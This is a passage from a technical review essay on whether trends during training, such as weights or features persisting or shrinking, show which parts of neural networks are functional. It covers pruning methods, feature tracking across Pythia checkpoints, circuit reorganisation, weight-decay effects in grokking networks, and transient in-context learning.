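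| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Connections fixed at the start | 65.8% |
| Smallest deleted, new ones added at random | 69.6% |
| Smallest deleted, new ones added by gradient | 72.0% |
| Full network, pruned gradually | 73.9% |
| Full network, not pruned | 76.8% |

The gain over fixed connections is weak evidence of how often trends mislead, because the starting connections were random. The 2.4-point gap between the two ways of adding connections is more relevant, because it shows that the loss gradient can identify useful connections that have no size or history. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that choosing which weights to restore is often harder than choosing which to remove, because absent weights are all zero. The movement score doesn't help if deletion has erased a weight's value, because each term in the sum is then zero, however much restoring the weight would lower the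 loss.

### Damage to rare examples

Average accuracy can also hide what a pruned network has lost. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet at each of several levels of magnitude pruning. They then tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed by more or less than the average.

| Weights deleted | Average accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
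|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

About 50 classes would pass the statistical test by chance, so the result for 30% pruning is weak, though the later results are not. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which pruning changed the networks' most common answer. At 90% pruning, the answer changed on 5,136 images, about a tenth of the test set. Some of these were probably close calls, where any change to the networks would have changed the answer, because storing the weights at lower precision changed the most common answer on about 2,000 images while average accuracy stayed almost the same.

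The affected images were unusually hard to classify. Unpruned networks correctly classified only 40% of a sample of them, compared with 77% of the whole test set. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. Labels were wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning may therefore have removed some memorised errors. But pruned networks were also more sensitive to blurred, noisy and otherwise unusual pictures, which suggests that some of the deleted weights had helped with such inputs.

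This is a practical case of the problem with premise 5, that average loss may be the wrong standard for function. Hooker and colleagues studied magnitude pruning, but the movement score seems open to the same problem. It adds up gradients from ordinary training batches, so if a weight matters for one example in 10,000, that example contributes to the weight's score only once per epoch, and the other examples' contributions can easily outweigh it.

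*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into features, to compare language models before and after pruning. Rare features survived pruning far better than frequent ones in every model tested and with both pruning methods. This doesn't contradict Hooker and colleagues, because a rare feature is different from a rare example. A hard image may depend on a combination of common features, and a feature can survive in the activations after the model has lost the ability to use it.

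### Pruning large language models

The most widely used pruning methods for large language models involve no training, so they have no trend to use. One of them, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input (*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, 2026). *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradient information, but takes it from the finished model.

*Systematic Weight Evaluation for Pruning Large Language Models* (2025) uses the training history by averaging each weight's size across epochs, giving recent epochs more influence. This is close to the persistence inference, since a weight scores well by staying large. It can rank weights differently from movement pruning. Suppose two weights finish at the same size, one after shrinking and the other after growing. As long as earlier epochs contribute to the average, the weight that shrank scores higher, whereas movement pruning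 would usually favour the one that grew.

Two methods from autumn 2026 use the size of gradients from training but ignore their sign. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, delete weights in 32 stages and train a small share of the remaining ones between cuts. They score each weight by multiplying its current size by the average absolute value of its gradient since the last cut. This worked better than using weight size alone, and its advantage grew with the share of weights deleted. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. With 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights deleted, perplexity was 21.0 with their method and 28.0 with the previous best method they tested, compared with 5.5 for the unpruned model. Deleted weights never return, so gradual pruning can work well without regrowth.

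Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, instead score each weight by

½ × v × w²

where v is a running average of the weight's squared gradients, which the Adam optimizer already keeps. They compared their method on the same model with magnitude pruning followed by an equal amount of retraining.

| Weights deleted | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
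| 70% | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 20.5 | 13.5 |
| 99% | 50.4 | 19.7 |

As in the original BERT results, pruning by magnitude alone works nearly as well at moderate levels of pruning and much worse at extreme levels. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the magnitude method made all its cuts at once, while Jang and colleagues made theirs gradually.

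Neither of these scores uses the direction in which a weight moves, which was the main idea of movement pruning. Sanh and colleagues had found keeping the direction useful, but it has a drawback for weights that have finished learning. If rainy deliveries were 10 minutes late only on average, different batches would push the rain weight up and down around 10. The pushes would largely cancel in the movement score, but not in an average of absolute or squared gradients.

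Jang and colleagues use v as an easily computed substitute for the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weight changes. In the original courier model, the true curvature for the rain weight is 1, so the formula gives ½ × 1 × 10² = 50. Deleting the weight would raise the loss by exactly this amount, whether training had raised the weight from 0 or lowered it from 15.

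## What happens to features and circuits as language models train?

Features are harder to follow through training than individual weights, which keep their place in the network. A feature's direction can turn as the weights change, and different neurons can come to represent it. Before researchers can plot a feature's size over training, they have to decide which patterns at different checkpoints count as the same feature.

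### Following a feature across checkpoints

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_nd_n

Here, a is the vector of activations at one position in a text, b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps nearly all the f_i at zero, so only a few features are active at each position.

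An autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 12 at one checkpoint has no connection to feature 12 at the next. One solution is to train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, recorded how active each feature was at the same 20,000 positions in text. They then paired the features of neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation between partners. A pair counted as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5. A feature with no match at the next checkpoint had "died", and one with no match at the previous checkpoint had been "born".

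The other solution is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. Each feature has one activation f_i shared by all the checkpoints but a separate direction at each checkpoint. Training penalises active features in proportion to the length of their directions, so a direction shrinks to almost nothing at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activations. The direction's length can therefore be used as the feature's size at that checkpoint. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked this by training simple classifiers to detect each feature from the activations at each checkpoint. The classifiers made fewer errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

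Using the final checkpoint's autoencoder on every earlier checkpoint would be simpler, but it can miss features that were present earlier in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this on the weights that turn Pythia-160M's last activations into word scores, and the autoencoder failed on early checkpoints.

Matching errors can affect both methods. Both also measure only whether a feature is present in the activations, not whether later layers use it.

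### Most features last

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints from each. Some features were present in the random starting weights. These shrank suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000.

Most features in the smaller model persisted once they formed, staying above a minimum size at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, since only 21 checkpoints come from that step or later. Taken at face value, the persistence inference would imply that most of the model's learned features are functional.

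The ablations test only a small part of that conclusion. Ge and colleagues chose three tasks for Pythia-160M:

- making a verb agree with its subject
- continuing a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text
- indirect object identification, such as predicting "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

For each task, they estimated each feature's contribution, averaged the estimates over all checkpoints, and ranked the features. Removing a few tens of the 98,304 features disrupted the task at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few tens restored it. This is good evidence that those features matter for those tasks, but it doesn't show whether the tens of thousands of other features do anything.

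In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three different features also had the largest effect at different points in training. One marked compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk", and the other two marked the end of such phrases, one more accurately than the other. A feature's contribution can therefore fall because another feature has begun to perform part of its function.

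Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked each feature's effect on a task instead of its size. They compared Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and calculated what share of a feature's total effect fell at each checkpoint c:

share at c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over all three checkpoints)

The model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement had risen above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off. Even so, many features had nearly all their effect at 4 billion tokens, and many others had nearly all of it at 286 billion. A feature that responded to "man" had 52%, 1% and 46% of its effect at three successive checkpoints. Someone who compared only the first two would conclude that the feature had disappeared during training.

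That example needs some caution because the effects are estimates from gradients, and the formula ignores whether a feature helped or hurt. Bayazit and colleagues also found that features important only at the first and last checkpoints were generally harder to interpret than the rest.

### Do lasting features matter more?

Stecher and colleagues tested the persistence inference most directly. They followed features in four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at the start of training and at six later checkpoints. They counted a feature as persistent if its chain of matches was stable at four or more of the six later checkpoints.

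Broader features were more likely to persist. In the 160M model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. (Features that are often active may also be easier to match.) Persistent features might therefore matter only because they are broad, so the test needed two control groups. The first was "root" features with shorter histories, which, like the persistent features, had many other features nested within the text they responded to. The second was "leaf" features, which had none nested in this way but were matched by layer and by how often they were active.

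The researchers removed each group of about 50 features from all four layers of the final model at once and measured the increase in loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A rise of 0.9 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls to about 41% of what it was.

| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M (95% interval) | Rise in loss, 410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
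| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Root, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaf | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The 410M result supports the persistence inference. Removing the persistent features did more than twice as much damage as removing either control group, and the gap between persistent features and non-persistent root features reappeared in every replication. The 160M result is weaker because the intervals for persistent features and non-persistent root features overlap widely. An interval for the difference would be more informative, since overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Removing root features with short histories still raised the loss by 0.57 nats, so a feature can be important without having lasted long.

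The leaf-feature control was supposed to provide a baseline near zero, and in the 160M model it did. In the 410M model, however, removing leaf features did more damage than removing the other control group, the non-persistent root features, and the two intervals are far apart. Something besides persistence probably affects how much damage removing 50 features does, and it could also explain part of the persistent group's larger effect.

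The inference from persistence to function looks weaker when the persistent features are split by whether they have a clear meaning. In the 160M model, 19 of the 51 persistent features had no clear meaning and mostly responded to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean script. Removing those 19 raised the average loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which responded to recognisable patterns such as word endings and linking words, raised it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17). Nearly two-thirds of the persistent features therefore had no measurable effect on the average loss. They may matter for rare text, or other features may have compensated for their removal, but their persistence alone would have been poor evidence that the model depended on them.

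Layer 17 of the 410M model was a partial exception in the other direction. None of its features from step 1,000 became persistent, but removing a group of early features from that layer still disturbed its activations far more than removing control features did.

### The same feature with a different effect

By step 1,000, persistent features were already active on much the same text as at the end of training. But their directions, which determine how they affect later layers, were still nearly unrelated to their final directions and kept changing throughout the rest of training. Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern using crosscoders, with most features changing direction sharply around step 1,000 and then rotating more slowly.

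To find out how much the direction mattered, Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 back into the final model. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the 160M model and 0.61 in the 410M model, slightly more than removing the persistent features did. The result shows that the features' final effect depended on changes made after step 1,000. It doesn't show that the features were useless at that step, because the network's later layers were also different then.

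This is a problem for premise 4 of the trend argument, that a structure's role stays the same. Someone who tracked only what these features responded to would see almost no change after the first 1% of training, while the features' effect on the model's predictions was still developing.

### A circuit that shrinks after the task is learned

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. The models had to choose the right verb in pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are", and a pair counted as correct only if both verbs were right. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1B scored 99.0%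 and the median for the Pythia-410M runs was 96.9%. By the end of training, these scores had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%.

To test whether a part of the network was responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the model thinks the right verb is than the wrong one. They then intervened in two ways:

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

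sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_opposite)

G_average is the gap after replacing the part's activations with their average. G_swapped is the gap after replacing them with their values from the opposite sentence, the plural one if the original is singular. G_opposite is the gap when the model reads the opposite sentence in full.

In the final Pythia-1B, G is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Averaging the activations of attention head 7 in layer 13 reduced G by 67%, to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Swapping its activations lowered G to −1.25, which is 68% of the drop to −3.48 that occurs when the model reads the opposite sentence, so its sufficiency is 68%.

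The table shows how the circuit in Pythia-1B changed. The neuron count is an estimate of how many top-ranked neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50% on both measures. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Step | Neurons | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
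| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

At first, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject. A head in layer 13 later took over, and the neurons gradually switched to getting the information from it. Eighteen of the 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were still in it at the end of training.

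The smaller models showed a similar but less regular pattern. In the eight runs without serious disruptions, the neuron count fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end, though it rose at some point in three of them. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs.

The other two runs had sudden loss spikes. One of these runs had a circuit of 12 neurons at step 50,000, and its loss spiked at about step 83,000. By the end of training, the circuit had 30 neurons, none of them among the original 12, but the model's accuracy on agreement hadn't dropped. The original 12 neurons were functional at step 50,000, but the model could handle agreement without them.

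### Were the lost neurons accidental?

The shrinkage inference would say that the 500 or so neurons that dropped out of Pythia-1B's circuit were accidental. The interventions at step 2,000 count against this. Averaging the activations of the 555 neurons removed half of the model's preference for the right verb, so as a group they were functional in the causal sense. Yao and colleagues had ranked them by how strongly they pushed the model towards the right verb, so they probably lowered the loss too. (The measurements were for whole groups, and some of the lowest-ranked neurons may have contributed almost nothing.)

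Some of the neurons lost from the circuit may also have kept contributing. Suppose 100 neurons contribute one unit each, so it takes 50 to supply half the total. If ten of them grow to ten units each, those ten now supply more than half. The circuit has shrunk from 50 neurons to ten, even though no neuron contributes less than before.

That only partly explains Pythia-1B, because the total gap hardly grew. Yao and colleagues also measured how much necessity a pool of 1,024 neurons added beyond that of the heads alone. The top 16 neurons accounted for 12% of this added necessity at step 2,000 and 52% at the end of training. The added necessity therefore became concentrated in fewer neurons, though lower-ranked ones still accounted for nearly half of it.

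Weight decay is unlikely to have caused the steepest part of the fall, when the neuron count went from 555 to 42 in 6,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay alone would leave an unused weight at about 84% of its original size after that many steps. The count probably fell because the loss gradient moved the function from some neurons to others, not because useless structure faded away.

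Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit forms by chance from features that help, and then acts as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. If they are right, the early circuit was useful, even though chance determined which neurons were in it. Testing whether the final circuit depended on those neurons would require suppressing them during training.

### The same algorithm in different heads

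*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that attention heads can change function while a model's performance stays steady. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head specialised in finding the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this ability towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer gained it.

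To see whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues studied indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence with "Mary" after "John" has appeared twice. They found that the final model does this in three stages. Some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated. Others then shift attention away from "John". A last group either copies "Mary" or lowers the score of "John".

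At each checkpoint, they searched again for the heads doing each job and measured how much of the effect passed through them. They used path patching, which changes the output of one group of heads and lets the change reach the model's answer only through a chosen later group. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each stage, and for more than 70% at the last stage. These shares stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed, even when individual heads started or stopped doing a job.

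The trend argument can therefore give opposite answers about the same computation. A plot of one head's copying score would show the copying disappearing during training, even though a plot of the whole copying stage would show that it persists. The second plot better indicates what the network needs, but drawing it requires already knowing the algorithm. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm is stable at this level of detail for only one simple task, and they warn that harder tasks may behave differently.

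Later work on the same task found less stability. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-1B, another open model, the circuit's necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage of training. It fell to 9–13% after the short final stages, which probably put more emphasis on data resembling the test tasks.

Behaviour isn't always steady either. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), Pythia-160M got worse at the task for part of training and then recovered, while its general loss kept falling. Putting one attention head's mature weights into the checkpoint where the model did worst restored part of the performance. The final circuit did not show that a different arrangement had controlled the model's answers earlier in training.

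### Neurons that leave and come back

Most of these studies use checkpoints thousands of steps apart, so a part that disappears and returns between checkpoints can seem to have been there throughout. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, using early checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart. For each of 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", Wilam listed the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it when it was used as code, compared with the same word in a comment or quoted text.

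Wilam had predicted that these lists would stop changing during training. None of the 169 lists stopped changing, although the method could have missed lists that settled gradually late in the run. Only 14% of the neurons listed at 84 billion tokens were still listed at 2 trillion.

For 16 of the constructs, the grammar strongly constrains what comes next. For example, the first line of a loop has to end in a colon. The model had mostly stopped improving on these predictions by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training, but its dependence on the listed neurons kept growing. Removing the neurons listed at each stage typically raised the loss by more than removing random neurons did, by 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. At the end of training, removing the neurons listed at 84 billion tokens raised the loss by only 0.14 nats more than removing random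 neurons, and the interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.42).

Of the neurons that dropped off a list, 57% came back at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of matched neurons that were off the list at the same time. Half of the absences lasted 10,000 steps or less. Judging shrinkage from two neighbouring checkpoints would therefore often have meant dismissing a neuron that was about to return.

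The overall response to a construct also got smaller during training in 148 of the 169 cases. Wilam could measure dependence for only 16 constructs, so the two results don't cover exactly the same cases, but together they suggest that a response can shrink while the model comes to depend on it more.

Wilam favours the explanation that many different sets of neurons can do the same job and that noise in training moves the model among them. Weight decay may contribute, but OpenCoder's developers did not publish their decay setting, and the weights in the one layer Wilam examined grew by more than 80%.

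Yao and colleagues found a much more stable core of neurons in Pythia. Wilam attributes the difference partly to how each study chose its neurons. Yao and colleagues selected a few dozen by their effect on one task, whereas each of Wilam's lists contains 7,373 neurons selected by what they respond to. Many of those neurons may have little effect on what the model writes next, in which case the loss would do little to preserve what they respond to.

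## When does training shrink something useful?

We can safely infer that a shrinking pattern is accidental only if training doesn't shrink useful ones. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B gives some reason to doubt this, because its function moved from one set of attention heads to another while accuracy stayed high. A stronger test is to prevent the shrinkage and see whether the network still solves the task the same way. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and colleagues ran this test on modular addition, which small networks usually solve by adding angles.

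They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31, using 60% of the 961 possible pairs. To measure how widely the first layer shared the work, they took the size a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and calculated the participation ratio:

PR = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n)² / (n × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_n²))

The ratio is 1 if all n neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1/n if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Multiplying the ratio by n gives an effective number of neurons. For example, four neurons with outgoing weights of sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 have a ratio of 16/40, or 0.4, which gives 1.6 effective neurons.

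In five training runs, all the networks had fitted their training examples by epoch 100, when the ratio was at least 0.997. The ratio had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500. It then changed by at most 0.05 through epoch 20,000. The finished networks had about 154 effective neurons each. About 84 of the 256 neurons in each network were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average size.

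Someone who knew the usual explanation of grokking would probably conclude that weight decay had removed about 100 accidental neurons along with the memorised answers.

### Neurons that lose to weight decay

Sager and colleagues tested what happens if every neuron receives an equally strong learning signal. They measured a neuron's signal by the size of the loss gradient on its incoming weights. At each step, they rescaled the gradients in the first layer to the same size without changing their directions:

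new gradient = old gradient × (average size in the layer / size for this neuron)

The participation ratio of the finished networks rose from 0.60 to 0.99, or about 254 effective neurons. The training loss stayed within a few percent of its usual value, but accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. This drop in accuracy disappeared in wider networks. With 2,048 neurons per layer, both versions reached 99.8%, although the ordinary one had 332 effective neurons and the equalised one had 2,046.

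Both versions still added angles. A formula of the expected kind, fitted only to the training pairs, gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The equalised networks spread their dependence over more frequencies, so keeping only the six strongest left accuracy at 69%, compared with 86% in the ordinary networks. But the general method clearly didn't require the network to lose 100 neurons.

The neurons faded because of how the optimizer combined the gradient with weight decay. These networks used the older version of Adam, which adds the decay term to the gradient before scaling the step. Suppose two weights both equal 0.1 and the decay coefficient is 0.001, so decay pulls each towards zero with a strength of 0.0001. The loss pushes weight A away from zero with a strength of 0.001 and weight B with a strength of 0.00005. A grows and B shrinks, even though increasing B would reduce the loss.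 Adam then scales both steps to roughly the same size, so B shrinks about as fast as A grows.

In a network, this decline can reinforce itself. The learning signal that reaches a neuron's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weights, so a neuron that loses influence also learns less. At the learning rate of 0.001 used here, the formula for the decay timescale gives a million steps, but the neurons faded in fewer than 1,500 because of Adam's scaling.

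On this account, a neuron stays in use when its learning signal is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the loss, such as decay. Sager and colleagues tested this by changing the signal and the decay separately.

| Change to each neuron's update | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 84 |
| Learning signal equalised | 0.99 | 0 |
| Only the decay rescaled, to give the same ratio of signal to decay | 0.99 | 0 |
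| Signal equalised, decay rescaled to keep the original ratio | 0.57 | 92 |

In the last two rows, changing the decay alone kept all the neurons in use, but changing the decay and equalising the signal together did not. The ratio between the signal and the decay therefore determined how many neurons survived.

Other controls make it unlikely that the neurons faded because they were useless. In one, the researchers randomly assigned the neurons learning signals of unequal strength, and the circuit ended up about as concentrated as the signals. In another, they kept the usual spread of strengths but shuffled it among the neurons at every step, and the ratio stayed at 0.99. A neuron seems to fade when its signal stays weak for a long time, whatever makes the signal weak.

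The size of a neuron's outgoing weights is an imperfect measure of its importance, because larger incoming weights can compensate for smaller outgoing ones. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed neurons one at a time and calculated the participation ratio from how much each removal changed the right answer's score. This version rose from 0.42 to 0.80 when they equalised the signals.

They also changed the rule after the networks had generalised. When ordinary networks switched to equalised signals, the original ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.99 while accuracy stayed high. In the reverse switch, which is more relevant to the shrinkage inference, the ratio fell from 0.99 to 0.72 over 30,000 epochs and was still falling, with accuracy at 99.0%. The single-neuron ablations suggest that most of the layer was contributing to the answers before that switch, so training was shrinking neurons that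 had been useful, though the task and data had not changed.

Deleting the 62% of neurons with the smallest outgoing weights left the finished ordinary network's accuracy above 90%, whereas the equalised network could lose only 20% of its neurons before falling below that level. This supports calling the faded neurons accidental if "accidental" means only that the finished network can work without them. It doesn't show that they never contributed, or that they weren't useful for the task.

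### Does the lost structure matter?

In language models, losing neurons this way can make predictions worse. Sager and colleagues trained a model with 30 million parameters on simple children's stories, using the same older form of weight decay. About 24% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers (the layers between the attention layers) ended up nearly unused. When they matched each neuron's decay to its learning signal, that share fell to 1.3%, and the loss on new text fell slightly in all five runs, from an average of 1.378 to 1.367.

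That improvement suggests that at least some of the lost units could have been useful. AdamW, which applies decay separately, left only 0.9% of units nearly unused and had an even lower loss of 1.330. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, also trained with AdamW, already had a participation ratio of about 0.96, and equalising the signals didn't change it. This cause of false dismissals therefore matters much less with AdamW, although it can return in some settings where AdamW also decays the parameters of normalization layers.

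Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, can lose neurons for a different reason. It adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix at once, which can leave some neurons with very small updates. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) found that these neurons can get stuck in that state and eventually stop contributing, and also found dead neurons in publicly available models trained with Muon. The paper's optimizer, also called Aurora, makes the updates more even. It prevented neurons from dying in all the paper's experiments and gave a lower loss than Muon in models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Some of that gain may have come from better updates to neurons that would have survived anyway.

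The faded neurons in the addition networks also served as spare capacity. Sager and colleagues took networks that could already add, retrained them to subtract, and counted the epochs until accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90%.

| Starting network | Epochs to learn subtraction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary addition network | 652 |
| The same network without its nearly unused neurons | 1,204 |
| Equalised addition network | 1,480 |
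| New network | 1,300 |

Removing the nearly unused neurons had left accuracy on addition at 99.6%, so an ablation on the original task would have shown that they did almost nothing. Yet they accounted for about two-thirds of the ordinary network's advantage over the equalised one. They gave no such advantage on tasks that needed only a different final step, such as adding 7 to the answer. Multiplication took longer to learn when training started from an addition network than when it started from scratch.

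The shrinkage was useful in one respect, because it left neurons free to learn something new later. The equalised network, which had no nearly unused neurons, learned subtraction more slowly. This doesn't mean that the shrunken neurons had a hidden function in performing addition.

The ordinary network was also less resistant to damage. When the researchers repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss reduced accuracy most, the ordinary network's accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals, and the equalised network's after 61. The training loss doesn't measure resistance to damage, so training can reduce it without any sign in the loss curve.

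### When one strategy replaces another

Training can also shrink a whole strategy that can still do the task. One example is in-context learning, in which a model works out what to do from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer in which this ability appeared early in training and later faded.

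Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the network to label. The third was always a different drawing of one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 characters also kept the same label throughout training. This allowed two strategies:

- **In-context learning:** find the matching character in the prompt and copy the label next to it.
- **Constrained recall:** remember which label the character had in training, and pick that label from the two in the prompt. (Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.)

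To tell in-context learning from constrained recall, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. In-context learning then gives the new label, while constrained recall gives the old one. Early in training, the network mostly gave the new label. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which the network almost always gave the old label.

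For part of training, in-context learning was the main way the network got its answers right, and it lowered the loss. It was therefore functional in both the causal and loss senses before a different strategy replaced it. Someone who inferred from its shrinkage that it was accidental would be wrong.

The strategies also shared attention heads in the second layer, which found the right label and copied it to the output. The main change was in the first layer. Heads there at first linked each label to the character before it, but later attended mainly to the label itself, probably to retrieve information the network had stored about the matching character.

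Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks still showed the rise and fall of in-context learning. When they kept the first layer fixed from some checkpoint onwards, the balance between the strategies stopped changing. So a researcher tracking the second-layer heads would see them persist after the strategy they originally supported had gone.

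Constrained recall, the strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning, had even helped it to appear. Networks struggled when their training data allowed only in-context learning, but they learned it quickly if they started with the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training and kept that layer fixed. A second layer from a network trained only on constrained recall also worked, but only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that the layer was too undeveloped, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

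To explain how a strategy can appear and then vanish, Singh and colleagues built a simple model with the loss

L = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

L₁ and L₂ measure how far each strategy is from being fully learned. The vectors a and d represent the parts unique to each strategy, and two other vectors inside L₁ and L₂ represent the parts they share. The last term, the competition term, increases the loss when a and d are both present. In-context learning is faster because a has only 20 numbers to learn, compared with 160 for d. But a loss of μL₂ remains when L₁ reaches zero, whereas the first term vanishes when L₂ reaches zero. If μ is positive, the slower strategy therefore eventually replaces the faster one as the competition term pushes a back to zero, but if μ is zero, the faster strategy can stay.

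This suggested that in-context learning would last if it worked as well as constrained recall in the long run. Singh and colleagues made the matching easier by using exactly the same drawing in the example and the question. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer. It was useful with both kinds of data, but it lasted only when constrained recall had no long-term advantage.

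This kind of decline may have causes other than competition between circuits. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), in-context learning can also fade in networks that never form the second-layer heads involved here. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), Turnbull and Simon found a similar rise and fall in kernel machines. These models learn how to weight a fixed set of features, so they can't build or dismantle circuits.

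Each prompt in the task contained examples of a linear rule, and all the training prompts came from a limited set of rules. With more training data, the kernel machines learned increasingly complex terms of the function that best fits those rules. The simpler terms, up to the third degree, happen to approximate a general method that also works for new rules. The later terms pull the predictions towards the nearest rule from training. Error on familiar rules therefore keeps falling, while error on new rules falls and then rises.

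This gives a defender of the shrinkage inference a better reply than saying that the final strategy has the lower loss. If Turnbull and Simon are right, the general method may only be an unfinished version of the memorised one. When the general method seems to disappear, the model would then have kept the simpler terms and added others. The defender can reply that in such cases the inference doesn't wrongly dismiss a useful component, because no component shrank.

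It is less convincing for the handwriting task, where the checkpoint experiments show that the first-layer heads changed what they did. This evidence suggests that the pattern was replaced rather than accidental. In both tasks, the model also became worse at something outside its training data, either using new labels or following new rules. Whether that counts as losing something useful depends on whether training loss is the right measure of usefulness.

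### Parts that matter mainly during learning

Other structures may help a network learn without being needed once it is trained. The best-known candidates are class-selective neurons in image classifiers. Strongly suppressing them did harm only when the suppression began in the first epoch.

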